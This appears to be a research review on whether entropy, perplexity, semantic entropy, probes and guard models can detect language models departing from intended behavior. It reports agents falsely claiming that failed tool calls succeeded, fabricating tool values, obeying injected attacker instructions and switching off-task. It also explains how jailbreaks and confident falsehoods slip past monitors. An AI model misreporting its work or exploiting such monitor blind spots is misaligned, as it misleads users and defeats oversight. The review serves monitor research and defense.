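# Can output entropy and internal uncertainty signals show that a language model has left its intended behavior?

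## What the signals measure and how a monitor is judged

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model picks one. Developers shape those probabilities through training and written instructions so that the model answers questions, refuses certain requests and operates tools (a calendar, a search engine, a customer database) as they want it to. This is its intended behavior, and any output or action outside it is a departure. Since training does not prevent every departure, developers also run monitors, programs that score conversations as they happen and raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Some monitors measure how uncertain the model is, in the hope that it will be less certain what to write next when it departs from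 its intended behavior. Others look for the bad behavior directly.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that both sorts of monitor should catch. A user asks an assistant to create a workout playlist with three named songs. The assistant calls the function that creates playlists and gets an error, but tells the user that the playlist exists.

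Agents built on recent models do this too. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to clean up a Gmail inbox, exhausted its query quota, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with a visible tool failure and found false claims of success in 22.8% of responses under an ordinary prompt. In the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% when the user insisted on a forced choice and near zero when the user applied no pressure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents assert a value their tool never returned, or invent a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases. This happens mostly when the tool's response doesn't indicate the failure, whereas the playlist function's response did.

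Whether a monitor would flag the playlist conversation depends on what it measures. An uncertainty monitor measures only the model's confidence as it wrote the false sentence. A guard model, which is a language model trained or prompted to judge whether a conversation is safe, receives the whole transcript, including the error message, but has to recognize the false report as bad.

### Token entropy and perplexity

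Suppose the model gives the i-th token in its vocabulary the probability pᵢ. The token entropy at that point in the text is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token holds all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely.

If a model has only four candidates for the next token, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.25 to the entropy and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.23, for a total of 0.94 nats. An even split among the four would give 1.39 nats, and a split of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 0.17. Entropy doesn't depend on which token has which probability, so it would still be 0.17 if the token at 0.97 were the first word of a lie.

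A reply contains many tokens, so a monitor has to combine their entropies into one score. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which applies such scores to models that control robots, tests both the mean and the maximum. The maximum is the entropy of the least certain token, while the mean gives a smoother estimate. The choice matters for the playlist reply, where the falsehood takes up a few words and much of the rest is song titles copied from the user.

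Perplexity looks similar on paper. For a text of N tokens, let p(wₜ) be the probability the model gave to the t-th token in view of everything before it. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wₜ))

A perplexity of 10 means that the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities was one in ten. Perplexity scores a particular text, unlike entropy, which scores the whole distribution from which a text might come. In the earlier example with four candidates, if the text continues with the 0.7 token, that token's perplexity is 1/0.7, or 1.43. If it continues with one of the 0.1 tokens, the perplexity is 10. The entropy is 0.94 nats in both cases because the distribution is the same.

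Perplexity can therefore be computed for words the model did not write, such as a user's prompt or a tool's error message. The scoring model can also be different from the assistant. Feng and colleagues train a separate model only on safe conversations and treat high perplexity under it as a sign that a conversation is unlike the model's training data.

Perplexity can rise while entropy falls after a failed tool call. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) replaced one genuine tool result with an error message in each of 53 simulated retail customer-service tasks and computed both measures with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Given only the tool's description, the error message had higher perplexity (lower probability per token) than the genuine result in all 53 tasks. With the genuine results, the entropy over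 the agent's 17 possible next actions (calling one of 16 tools or replying to the user) had a median of about 0.005 nats, against a possible maximum of 2.83, so the agent was nearly certain what to do next. In 15 of the 22 tasks where entropy was above 0.01 nats with the genuine result, the error message lowered it below that level.

Low entropy was not a bad sign in that experiment, because when the agent's most likely action changed, it was usually to look up the order again, which is sensible. The experiment also covers only the next action of one small model, and doesn't test false reports to users. Still, it shows that an agent's entropy can stay low after an improbable input. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports a similar pattern on mathematics and science questions, where token entropy often fell after a tool responded, whether the final answer was right or wrong.

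On this evidence, an entropy monitor would probably not flag the playlist reply. A perplexity monitor would register a rise at the error message, but the rise would be the same if the assistant then reported the error honestly. It might also be too small to matter. In a 300-token conversation with a perplexity of 3, ten tokens with a probability of one in a thousand raise the overall perplexity only to about 3.6. Feng and colleagues observed this dilution in their tool-call examples, where few tokens were anomalous and they had little effect on the average over the conversation.

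### Semantic entropy

Another weakness of token entropy is that it mixes uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings that give the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues therefore compute entropy over meanings in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

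They first sample several answers to the same prompt, ten in most of their experiments, changing only the random seed. Next they group the answers by mutual entailment: two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes that judgment (they settled on GPT-3.5). The last step is to take the entropy of the groups,

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c. It comes from adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group or, where token probabilities are out of reach, from simply counting answers.

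Suppose a model answers a question about a capital city ten times, each time in different words. Seven answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille. Grouping the answers by meaning gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. If each wording counted as its own group, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the same as if the model had named ten different cities.

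Grouping answers by meaning requires judgment and can go wrong. Asked when a television service launched, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so Farquhar and colleagues found that their method indicated uncertainty where there was hardly any. Small samples can cause the opposite error. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) shows that the counting version tends to come out too low with ten samples, because rare meanings are missed. In a simple model of how common different meanings are, ten samples should miss at least one if there are more than four.

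For the playlist, semantic entropy would measure how much ten fresh replies to the same error message disagree. If seven claimed success and three admitted the error, the score would be 0.61 nats, and it would be the same if seven admitted the error and three claimed success. If all ten agreed, the score would be zero, whether they were honest or false.

### Probes and guard models

Between reading a token and producing the next one, a language model computes long lists of numbers, one list per layer for each token. These are its activations. They hold more than the final probabilities reveal, and a small classifier trained on them, a probe, can often recover part of it. The simplest probe is a weighted sum. If x is the list of activations, the probe computes

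score = σ(w · x + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

A probe learns to detect whatever its training data labels, so an uncertainty probe learns to predict uncertainty. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) built one in *Semantic Entropy Probes* by running a model on thousands of quiz-style questions and saving its activations at a chosen layer and token. They then sampled ten answers per question, computed their semantic entropy, labeled it high or low, and trained the probe to predict that label from the saved activations. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Once trained, the probe needs no further sampling and can work from the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer.

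A behavior probe has the same mathematical form but is trained on examples of a specific kind of bad behavior. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using prompts labeled for whether the user was seeking help with a cyberattack. These probes score the user's input, but probes can also score the model's output as it is generated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies linear probes to each token of the response and smooths the scores across neighboring tokens, so that a single outlier does not cause the whole response to be flagged.

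Neither probe is designed for the playlist case. The uncertainty probe would estimate whether the reply was likely to vary, so it would also miss a consistent falsehood. Nothing in the reply would trigger the cyberattack probe. A behavior probe for this case would need training examples of assistants misreporting their tools, so someone would have to anticipate the problem.

Guard models take text as input. Feng and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained language model on conversations labeled "safe" or "unsafe" so that it outputs a probability of "unsafe". Other guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Guard models and behavior probes are both behavioral classifiers, which are monitors trained or prompted to recognize bad behavior itself.

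Feng and colleagues' guard model passed the conversation, even though its input contained both the error message and the false claim. Function calls in its training data always succeeded and were labeled "safe", so the model learned to classify function calls as safe.

Narrow training data explains only part of the difficulty. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five general-purpose language models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, even when the judge had the full task specification. Confident closing phrases such as "successfully" swayed the judges regardless of what had happened in the database. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on labeled examples of this failure reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.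 The playlist transcript should be easier for a judge told to compare claims with tool results, because it contains an explicit error, while Advani's judges often had to work out from a long record that something had gone wrong.

### Access and cost

Who can use a signal depends on what the model's operator exposes. The costs below are per reply, after any training.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra model runs |
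|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Probabilities of all candidate tokens, or of the leading ones for an approximation | None |
| Perplexity | Probability of each token in the text | None, or one pass if a separate model does the scoring |
| Semantic entropy | Text alone for the counting version | Typically 5 to 10 generations, plus entailment checks |
| Uncertainty probe | Activations | None |
| Behavior probe | Activations | None |
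| Guard model | Text | One run of a second model |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model has access to all of this, but a customer who uses a model through a company's interface has less. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek let users retrieve token log probabilities, but that entropies computed from the returned values are probably slightly too low. Users can also run the text through an open-weight model and compute the entropy there. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, warn that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the text.

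Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary generation, while their probe adds almost none. Grouping the sampled answers by meaning takes further computation, since ten answers that all differ in meaning require 45 comparisons, each in both directions. According to Kramár and colleagues, checking every interaction with a second model as capable as the first can double the total cost, while their best probes matched or beat such classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Uncertainty signals therefore have no inherent computational advantage over behavioral classifiers, because a behavior probe takes the same computation as an uncertainty probe. Repeated sampling and second models require far more.

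### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Every monitor here computes a number and raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. Recall is the share of real departures that the monitor flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) instead reports the miss rate, the share that the monitor fails to flag, so a miss rate of 30% is a recall of 70%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable conversations that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right.

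Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Researchers therefore often compare monitors by their recall at a fixed false positive rate. Feng and colleagues set each threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations exceed it, then count how many bad conversations do.

Many papers instead report the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half:

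AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a bad case and S⁻ is the score of a good one. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods but can badly mislead anyone who has to run a monitor. If a monitor scores 8% of acceptable conversations above every departure and the other 92% below every departure, its AUROC is 0.92. But at a threshold that flags 5% of acceptable conversations, all of its alarms are false and its recall is zero.

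*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a probe used to monitor an agent that had just read a tool result containing an attacker's instructions. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set beforehand for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. The sample was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance. But if the probe's true recall had been 10%, it would have missed all 38 only about 2% of the time.

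Gao also distinguishes the false positive rate per check from the rate per conversation. If a monitor checks an acceptable conversation n times and each check has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and ten checks, that is about 40%. The difference matters for any signal that produces a score at every token or step, such as token entropy or the output of a streaming probe.

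Establishing a low false positive rate also takes data. By Gao's formula, at least 59 independent acceptable examples are needed to have 95% confidence that any threshold's false positive rate is below 5%, and at least 299 are needed for a rate below 1%.

### Why rare departures change the arithmetic

In a hypothetical example, an assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 contain a departure, and a monitor has 50% recall at a 1% false positive rate. The monitor flags 50 of the 100 departures, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable conversations, so about one alarm in 200 is correct.

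Better recall hardly helps. If the monitor caught all 100 departures at the same false positive rate, 99 out of 100 alarms would still be false. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01%, with recall left at 50%, would leave about 100 false alarms and 50 true ones, which a reviewer could handle.

The general formula, in the form that Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use, is

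precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · FPR)

where π is the share of conversations that contain a departure and FPR is the false positive rate. The point is an old one in computer security. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considered a small computer installation with a million log records a day, 20 of them the traces of intruders. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

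Published tests of monitors rarely resemble such conditions. Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets in eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or malfunctioning agents. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be about 80% on a test set that was half attacks.

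A monitor with a precision of one in 200 can still be useful. Its 10,049 alarms contain 50 departures, whereas a random sample of 10,049 conversations from the hypothetical million would be expected to contain about one. If an alarm only sends the conversation to a slower, more accurate check, the false alarms may be acceptable. If it ends the conversation, 9,999 legitimate conversations are cut off. Uncertainty signals are prone to false alarms because a model is often uncertain while behaving as intended. For example, a model asked for the next line of a poem should have many candidates.

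## What theory predicts

The case for using uncertainty to detect departures from intended behavior rests on how developers train models. When they fine-tune a model on examples of good replies, each token adds a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and training reduces the total. Reinforcement learning rewards good replies among those the model writes, which also moves probability toward them. On requests like those in training, the model should therefore put most of its probability on a few good continuations.

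An unfamiliar request might spread the probabilities out again, because training did not determine how the model should continue from it. A conflict between learned behaviors might do the same. If a user asks for working malware as a prop for a novel, parts of the prompt resemble requests the model learned to refuse and other parts resemble requests it learned to grant, so it may give substantial probability to both the opening of a refusal and the opening of a compliant answer.

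The argument about conflict is the sounder of the two. Training penalizes misplaced probability only on the training data, so it doesn't prevent the model from putting 99% on one continuation elsewhere. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier trained only on cats and dogs. The classifier may label an airplane as one of the two with high confidence if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

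### Four cases

Since confidence doesn't guarantee intended behavior, and uncertainty doesn't rule it out, there are four combinations.

| | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | An assistant names Paris as the capital of France | An assistant writes the next line of a poem, where many words would do |
| **Departure** | An assistant invents a detail in a biography and fluently builds on it | A jailbreak leaves an assistant equally likely to refuse or comply, and it complies |

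An entropy alarm would handle the capital and the jailbreak correctly, but it would give a false positive on the poem and miss most of the invented biography.

Ambiguous questions are harder to classify. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Who is the president of this country?", with no country named. An assistant behaving as intended should be uncertain here, so an alarm based on that uncertainty would be false. In practice, models often show little uncertainty about such questions.

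Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote three versions of each of 539 questions. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third lacks a detail needed to answer it. They then tested how well 16 uncertainty measures identified bad answers from five models, on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 is ideal.

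Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on questions with several. Mean token entropy fell from 0.593 to 0.405. The scores fell because if N answers are equally good and a model assigns each a probability of 1/N, each has a negative log probability of ln N, however accurate the model is on the subject.

Mixing the ambiguous questions with the single-answer ones also made every measure perform worse, for the opposite reason. The models almost never asked for clarification, but picked one interpretation and answered it with less uncertainty than they showed on questions they got wrong. If the developer wants the assistant to ask which country the user means, an assistant that immediately answers about the United States has departed from its intended behavior while showing little uncertainty.

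### Indecision between modes

How much entropy can a conflict between refusing and complying add? An answer requires some model of the conflict. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model's output distribution as a mixture of a well-behaved component P₊ and an ill-behaved one P₋,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where α is the weight of bad behavior before any prompt. A prompt then shifts the weights, much as evidence shifts the odds of a hypothesis. Call the component that produces a given answer the model's mode, M.

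The mixture is an illustration, not a description of a model's internal mechanism. Wolf and colleagues found that representations of good and bad behavior form separate clusters in Llama models, roughly as the mixture would suggest, but a real model need not have just two distinct modes. The simplification is useful because it gives a definite limit.

Let x be the prompt and Y what the model writes next. Then

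H(Y|x) = H(Y|x,M) + I(Y;M|x)

The first term on the right is the average entropy that remains once the mode is fixed, which covers ordinary variety in wording and content. The second is the mutual information between the output and the mode, which is the part of the entropy due to uncertainty about the mode. It is defined as H(Y|x) − H(Y|x,M), the amount by which knowing the mode would reduce uncertainty about the output, so the equation follows by rearrangement.

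Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(M|x) − H(M|x,Y). H(M|x,Y) cannot be negative, so indecision can contribute at most H(M|x), the uncertainty about the mode. With two modes, H(M|x) is largest when they are equally likely, at ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Suppose a model in its refusing mode opens with "I" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10%, and in its complying mode opens with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Here" 10%. The first-token entropy is 0.33 nats within either mode and 1.02 nats if the two modes are equally likely. If the prompt makes one mode 99% likely, the entropy drops to 0.38 nats, whether that mode is compliance or refusal.

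The information that all the tokens in an answer give about the mode adds up to at most ln 2 (0.69 nats) on average, however long the answer is. Over a 200-token reply, that is at most 0.0035 nats per token, whereas a single position in a poem with 20 equally likely next words has an entropy of 3.0 nats. A monitor that averages entropy over a reply would therefore have almost no chance of detecting uncertainty about the mode, but one that looks only at the first few tokens might.

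A stronger jailbreak doesn't necessarily produce a stronger signal, because uncertainty about the mode is greatest for jailbreaks that work about half the time. Wolf and colleagues prove that if α is above zero and the two components are different enough, some prompt will make the model behave almost entirely like P₋. They build it from sentences typical of P₋, each of which raises the odds of bad behavior on average. In a made-up case where α is one in 10,000 and every sentence multiplies the odds by 2.72, uncertainty about the mode starts at 0.001 nats. After nine sentences it reaches 0.69, with bad behavior at 45%. After 14 it is back down to 0.05, with bad behavior at 99%.

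The mode can also settle while the model is writing. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) develops a theory of "critical windows", short stretches of generation in which a feature of the final output becomes fixed. In the paper's model of a jailbreak, safe answers always start with some form of refusal, so the safe and harmful modes separate within the first few tokens. The window can also come later, as in an Anthropic demonstration where Claude switched from a coding task to browsing pictures of Yellowstone partway through. In the paper's model of this case, the modes are indistinguishable until the agent first decides to look for the pictures. The theory locates the point where the modes separate, but whether entropy visibly rises there depends on how evenly the two modes divide the probability.

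If these arguments are right, any signal of indecision should appear near the start of an answer, or at a single decision in a longer task, and then fade. There should be no such signal when the model has firmly learned the bad behavior, for example when an attacker has trained a hidden trigger into it, because the prompt then determines whether the model will misbehave before the answer begins.

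However, the first term of the equation, H(Y|x,M), can differ between modes, and that difference lasts for the whole answer. Refusals tend to be short and formulaic, so a harmful answer may well have higher entropy throughout. But a harmless answer, such as a soup recipe, would also have higher entropy than a refusal, so a monitor that relied on this difference would mostly detect compliance rather than harm.

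Entropy follows a similar course when a model invents facts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked the token entropy of Qwen3 models (open models from Alibaba) as they wrote long factual answers. Entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within one token. Unsupported claims that directly followed another had 28 to 34% lower semantic entropy than the first in a run, and they were nearly four times as numerous. Once a false statement is part of the text, the model can continue from it as predictably as from a true one. This doesn't test the 0.69-nat limit, because "supported" and "unsupported" are not modes in the sense of the equation. But an alarm that depends on the moment of choice would have the same difficulty here.

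### Missing knowledge and open questions

Even with the mode fixed, a model can be uncertain for two reasons. It may lack the knowledge to answer (epistemic uncertainty), or the question may allow more than one answer (aleatoric uncertainty). More training could remove only the first kind. Any uncertainty about "What is 2 + 3?" should be epistemic. A perfectly informed model would still be uncertain about "Who is the president of this country?"

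Hou and colleagues separate the two for ambiguous questions. Their method generates several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and has the model answer the question with each one attached. They then apply the equation above, with the clarification in place of the mode. Disagreement between the answers under different clarifications measures ambiguity, and the entropy that remains within each clarification is a rough estimate of missing knowledge. The method can't help when a question is clear but has many correct answers, such as a request to name an animal that lives in the desert, because there is no ambiguity to clarify.

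For such questions, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that one distribution over answers can't reveal how much knowledge is missing. Let p* be the true distribution of answers and p the model's. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

H(p*) is the uncertainty inherent in the question. KL(p*‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and increases as the two become more different, so it represents the model's missing knowledge.

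When a question has exactly one right answer, H(p*) is zero and missing knowledge is −ln p(right answer). High entropy then guarantees that the model is missing knowledge, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't have put much on the right answer. Low entropy suggests that the answer is right, as long as the model is usually right. This is why entropy works well as an error signal on quiz questions.

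If several answers can be right, the guarantee no longer holds. For any model distribution p over K answers, the missing knowledge is zero if the true distribution p* equals p. But if the only right answer is the one to which p assigns the lowest probability, that probability is at most 1/K, so the missing knowledge is at least ln K. Because p is the same in both cases, no formula that uses p alone can distinguish them.

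One question in their test data asks for the name of a princess in *Frozen*. A model might answer Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.63 nats. Both answers are correct, so this entropy doesn't reflect a gap in the model's knowledge. If the model split the same way between two possible birthplaces for a person, the entropy would be the same, but the model would be guessing.

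Tomov and colleagues measured how well several methods rank questions by how much knowledge the model lacks, using a scale similar to AUROC. Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on questions with one answer. It scored 0.52 to 0.59 on one set of questions with several answers and 0.57 to 0.67 on another. The theorem doesn't cover probes, which use activations instead of p, but linear probes also scored only 0.57 to 0.65 on the first of these sets and 0.56 to 0.59 on the second.

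Yadkori and colleagues designed a method for this problem in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). It relies on how well a model's answers hold up when the prompt contains misleading information. The method uses the model's responses to altered prompts, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. But in the tests by Tomov and colleagues, it did about as poorly as semantic entropy, scoring 0.53 to 0.60 on one set of open questions and 0.56 to 0.66 on the other. They attribute its poor performance to unrealistic assumptions about how models react to misleading information.

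These scores depend on a debatable idea of the truth, because Tomov and colleagues estimated p* from how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. A model that answered "Elsa" 99% of the time would count as missing 0.89 nats of knowledge, although its answer is good. Alignment training tends to narrow a model's answers in this way. The theorem doesn't depend on the estimate. A single entropy value combines missing knowledge, the openness of the question and any uncertainty between modes, so an operator who sees only the total can't recover the parts.

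### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

A monitor could instead look for unfamiliar inputs directly, as Feng and colleagues' perplexity monitor does. A model of normal data should assign low probability to inputs unlike the training data, which are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to new data of the kind it was trained on. They trained an image model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used it to score new photographs from that collection and pictures of house numbers from another. The house numbers got the higher likelihood, averaging 2.389 bits per dimension against 3.464 for the photographs (lower is more likely). With 3,072 dimensions per picture, the average difference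 is about 3,300 bits. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs. The failure also occurred with two other types of generative model, one of which generates an image step by step, as a language model generates text.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the variance of the data. Even the most probable result can be abnormal. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a perplexity of 1.11, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts. A typical sequence contains ten tails and has a perplexity of 1.38. A monitor that flags only high perplexity would miss the all-heads sequence. One that also flags unusually low perplexity would catch it, but would still miss a sequence of ten tails followed by 90 heads, because its perplexity is normal.

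Another possible signal is Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average of normal activations, scaled by how much normal activations vary in that direction. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and used this distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because telling airplanes, cats and trucks apart had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Computing the distance from only the most useful features raised the AUROC of larger classifiers by more than 10 points on average, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse.

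In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues extend their 2022 theorems on when a detector can learn from normal data alone. They call out-of-distribution detection learnable if the error of some training procedure approaches the best achievable error as normal examples accumulate, whatever the normal and abnormal data are within a given class.

Fang and colleagues prove that no procedure can always learn the best detector from normal data alone when normal and abnormal inputs overlap. For example, a chatbot's normal requests might concern chemistry and locks, while its abnormal requests are all about chemistry in one scenario and all about locks in another. If abnormal requests are common enough, the best detector flags chemistry in the first scenario and locks in the second. But the normal training data are the same in both, so any procedure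 produces the same detector, which can't be the best in both. Fang and colleagues also prove impossibility under some conditions without overlap, and conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

A detector can be useful, however, without working for every possible arrangement of data, and the theoretical results improve when the hardest arrangements are excluded. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a weaker definition of learnability, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the data. Even under this definition, it is not enough that normal and abnormal inputs don't overlap. But if every abnormal input lies more than some known distance from every normal one, a detector can accept whatever lies within that distance of a normal example and flag the rest. This detector never accepts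 an abnormal input, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as examples accumulate. Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from normal ones in content and style.

An operator who faces attacks padded with random characters may be in this favorable position, since the padding looks nothing like ordinary requests. The distance condition is less reassuring against an attacker who can revise the text until it resembles normal requests. A jailbreak in polite, ordinary English could easily be closer to the normal examples than an honest question in a rare dialect.

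### Unfamiliar and unintended

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can correctly flag an honest question in a rare dialect as unfamiliar, but if the assistant answers it well, the flag is a false alarm about the model's behavior. Unintended behavior can also follow a familiar request, as when a customer asks for a refund in the usual words and the assistant falsely says that the money is on its way.

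The distinction also depends on which training data we compare against. A trigger phrase that an attacker planted in the model's training data is familiar to the model but may be unfamiliar to a monitor trained on clean conversations.

Unfamiliar inputs are probably still riskier than familiar ones, because training has prepared the model less well for them. How well an OOD detector works as a monitor depends on how much riskier they are. Suppose 20,000 of a million conversations are unfamiliar, and departures are ten times as common among them, at one in 1,000 against one in 10,000 elsewhere. A perfect OOD detector would flag all 20,000 and catch the 20 departures among them, but it would miss the 98 departures in familiar conversations.

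## Experiments on factual errors

Developers want assistants to answer factual questions correctly, so a wrong answer departs from intended behavior even when the question is familiar. Researchers built most uncertainty signals to catch such errors, and in theory the signals should work better on questions with one right answer. Answer keys also let researchers grade thousands of answers with little effort.

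### Disagreement among sampled answers

Semantic entropy dates from 2023, but Farquhar and colleagues published its standard test in *Nature* in 2024. They used six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and took questions from five collections covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. For each question, they graded one answer and computed semantic entropy from ten others.

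Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and collection, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping the sampled answers by meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. Semantic entropy also did better than a classifier trained on activations to predict correctness, which scored 0.687.

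Farquhar and colleagues make this claim only for confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with the random seed. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning, cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a misconception.

### Predicting disagreement before the answer

Kossen and colleagues built probes that predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low, to avoid the computation that sampling requires. They divided the continuous entropy scores into these two groups at the cutoff that minimized the squared distances between the scores and their group's average. Across five models and four collections of questions, the probes predicted the labels with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95.

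Scores were only slightly lower when the probe used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. An operator could therefore try to prevent an error by having the assistant look something up or decline to answer. The highest scores call for some caution, because one biomedical collection contains many yes-or-no questions. These have few possible answers, so a probe can score well just by recognizing the type of question.

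A further experiment suggests that the probes do respond to the model's uncertainty. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although the probe had never been trained on prompts with passages.

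They also trained accuracy probes, which have the same form but are trained on labels of right and wrong answers. The two types of probe performed about equally well on the kinds of question used in training, with average differences of less than 3 AUROC points in either direction. The uncertainty probes did better on datasets neither had been trained on, by 2 to 10 points on average, depending on the model and answer length. Neither type matched methods that sample ten answers.

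Kossen and colleagues suggest that an accuracy probe may learn which subjects in the training questions the model is good at, and that this doesn't transfer to new questions. Uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so its representation in the activations may be more stable. This is a reason to prefer uncertainty probes for a monitor that has to work on unfamiliar inputs. However, the comparison depends on uncertainty and error being correlated, as they usually are on quiz questions.

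### Confidence in the first token

Newer work asks whether sampling is necessary at all. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, compute a score from the first token of the answer that carries content, after skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most likely candidates for that token, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, compute the entropy H, and define

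first-token confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

The result is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. An entropy of 0.94 nats, as in the earlier example with four candidates, gives a confidence of 0.80.

Gabriel and Wang compared first-token confidence with semantic agreement, the share of ten additional sampled answers that had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA. First-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for semantic agreement. It scored higher in all six combinations of model and question collection, but the difference was statistically significant in only three, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that it matches sampling. It requires generating about one-eleventh as much text as the sampling method. Asking the model to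 rate its own confidence from 0 to 100 scored 0.700.

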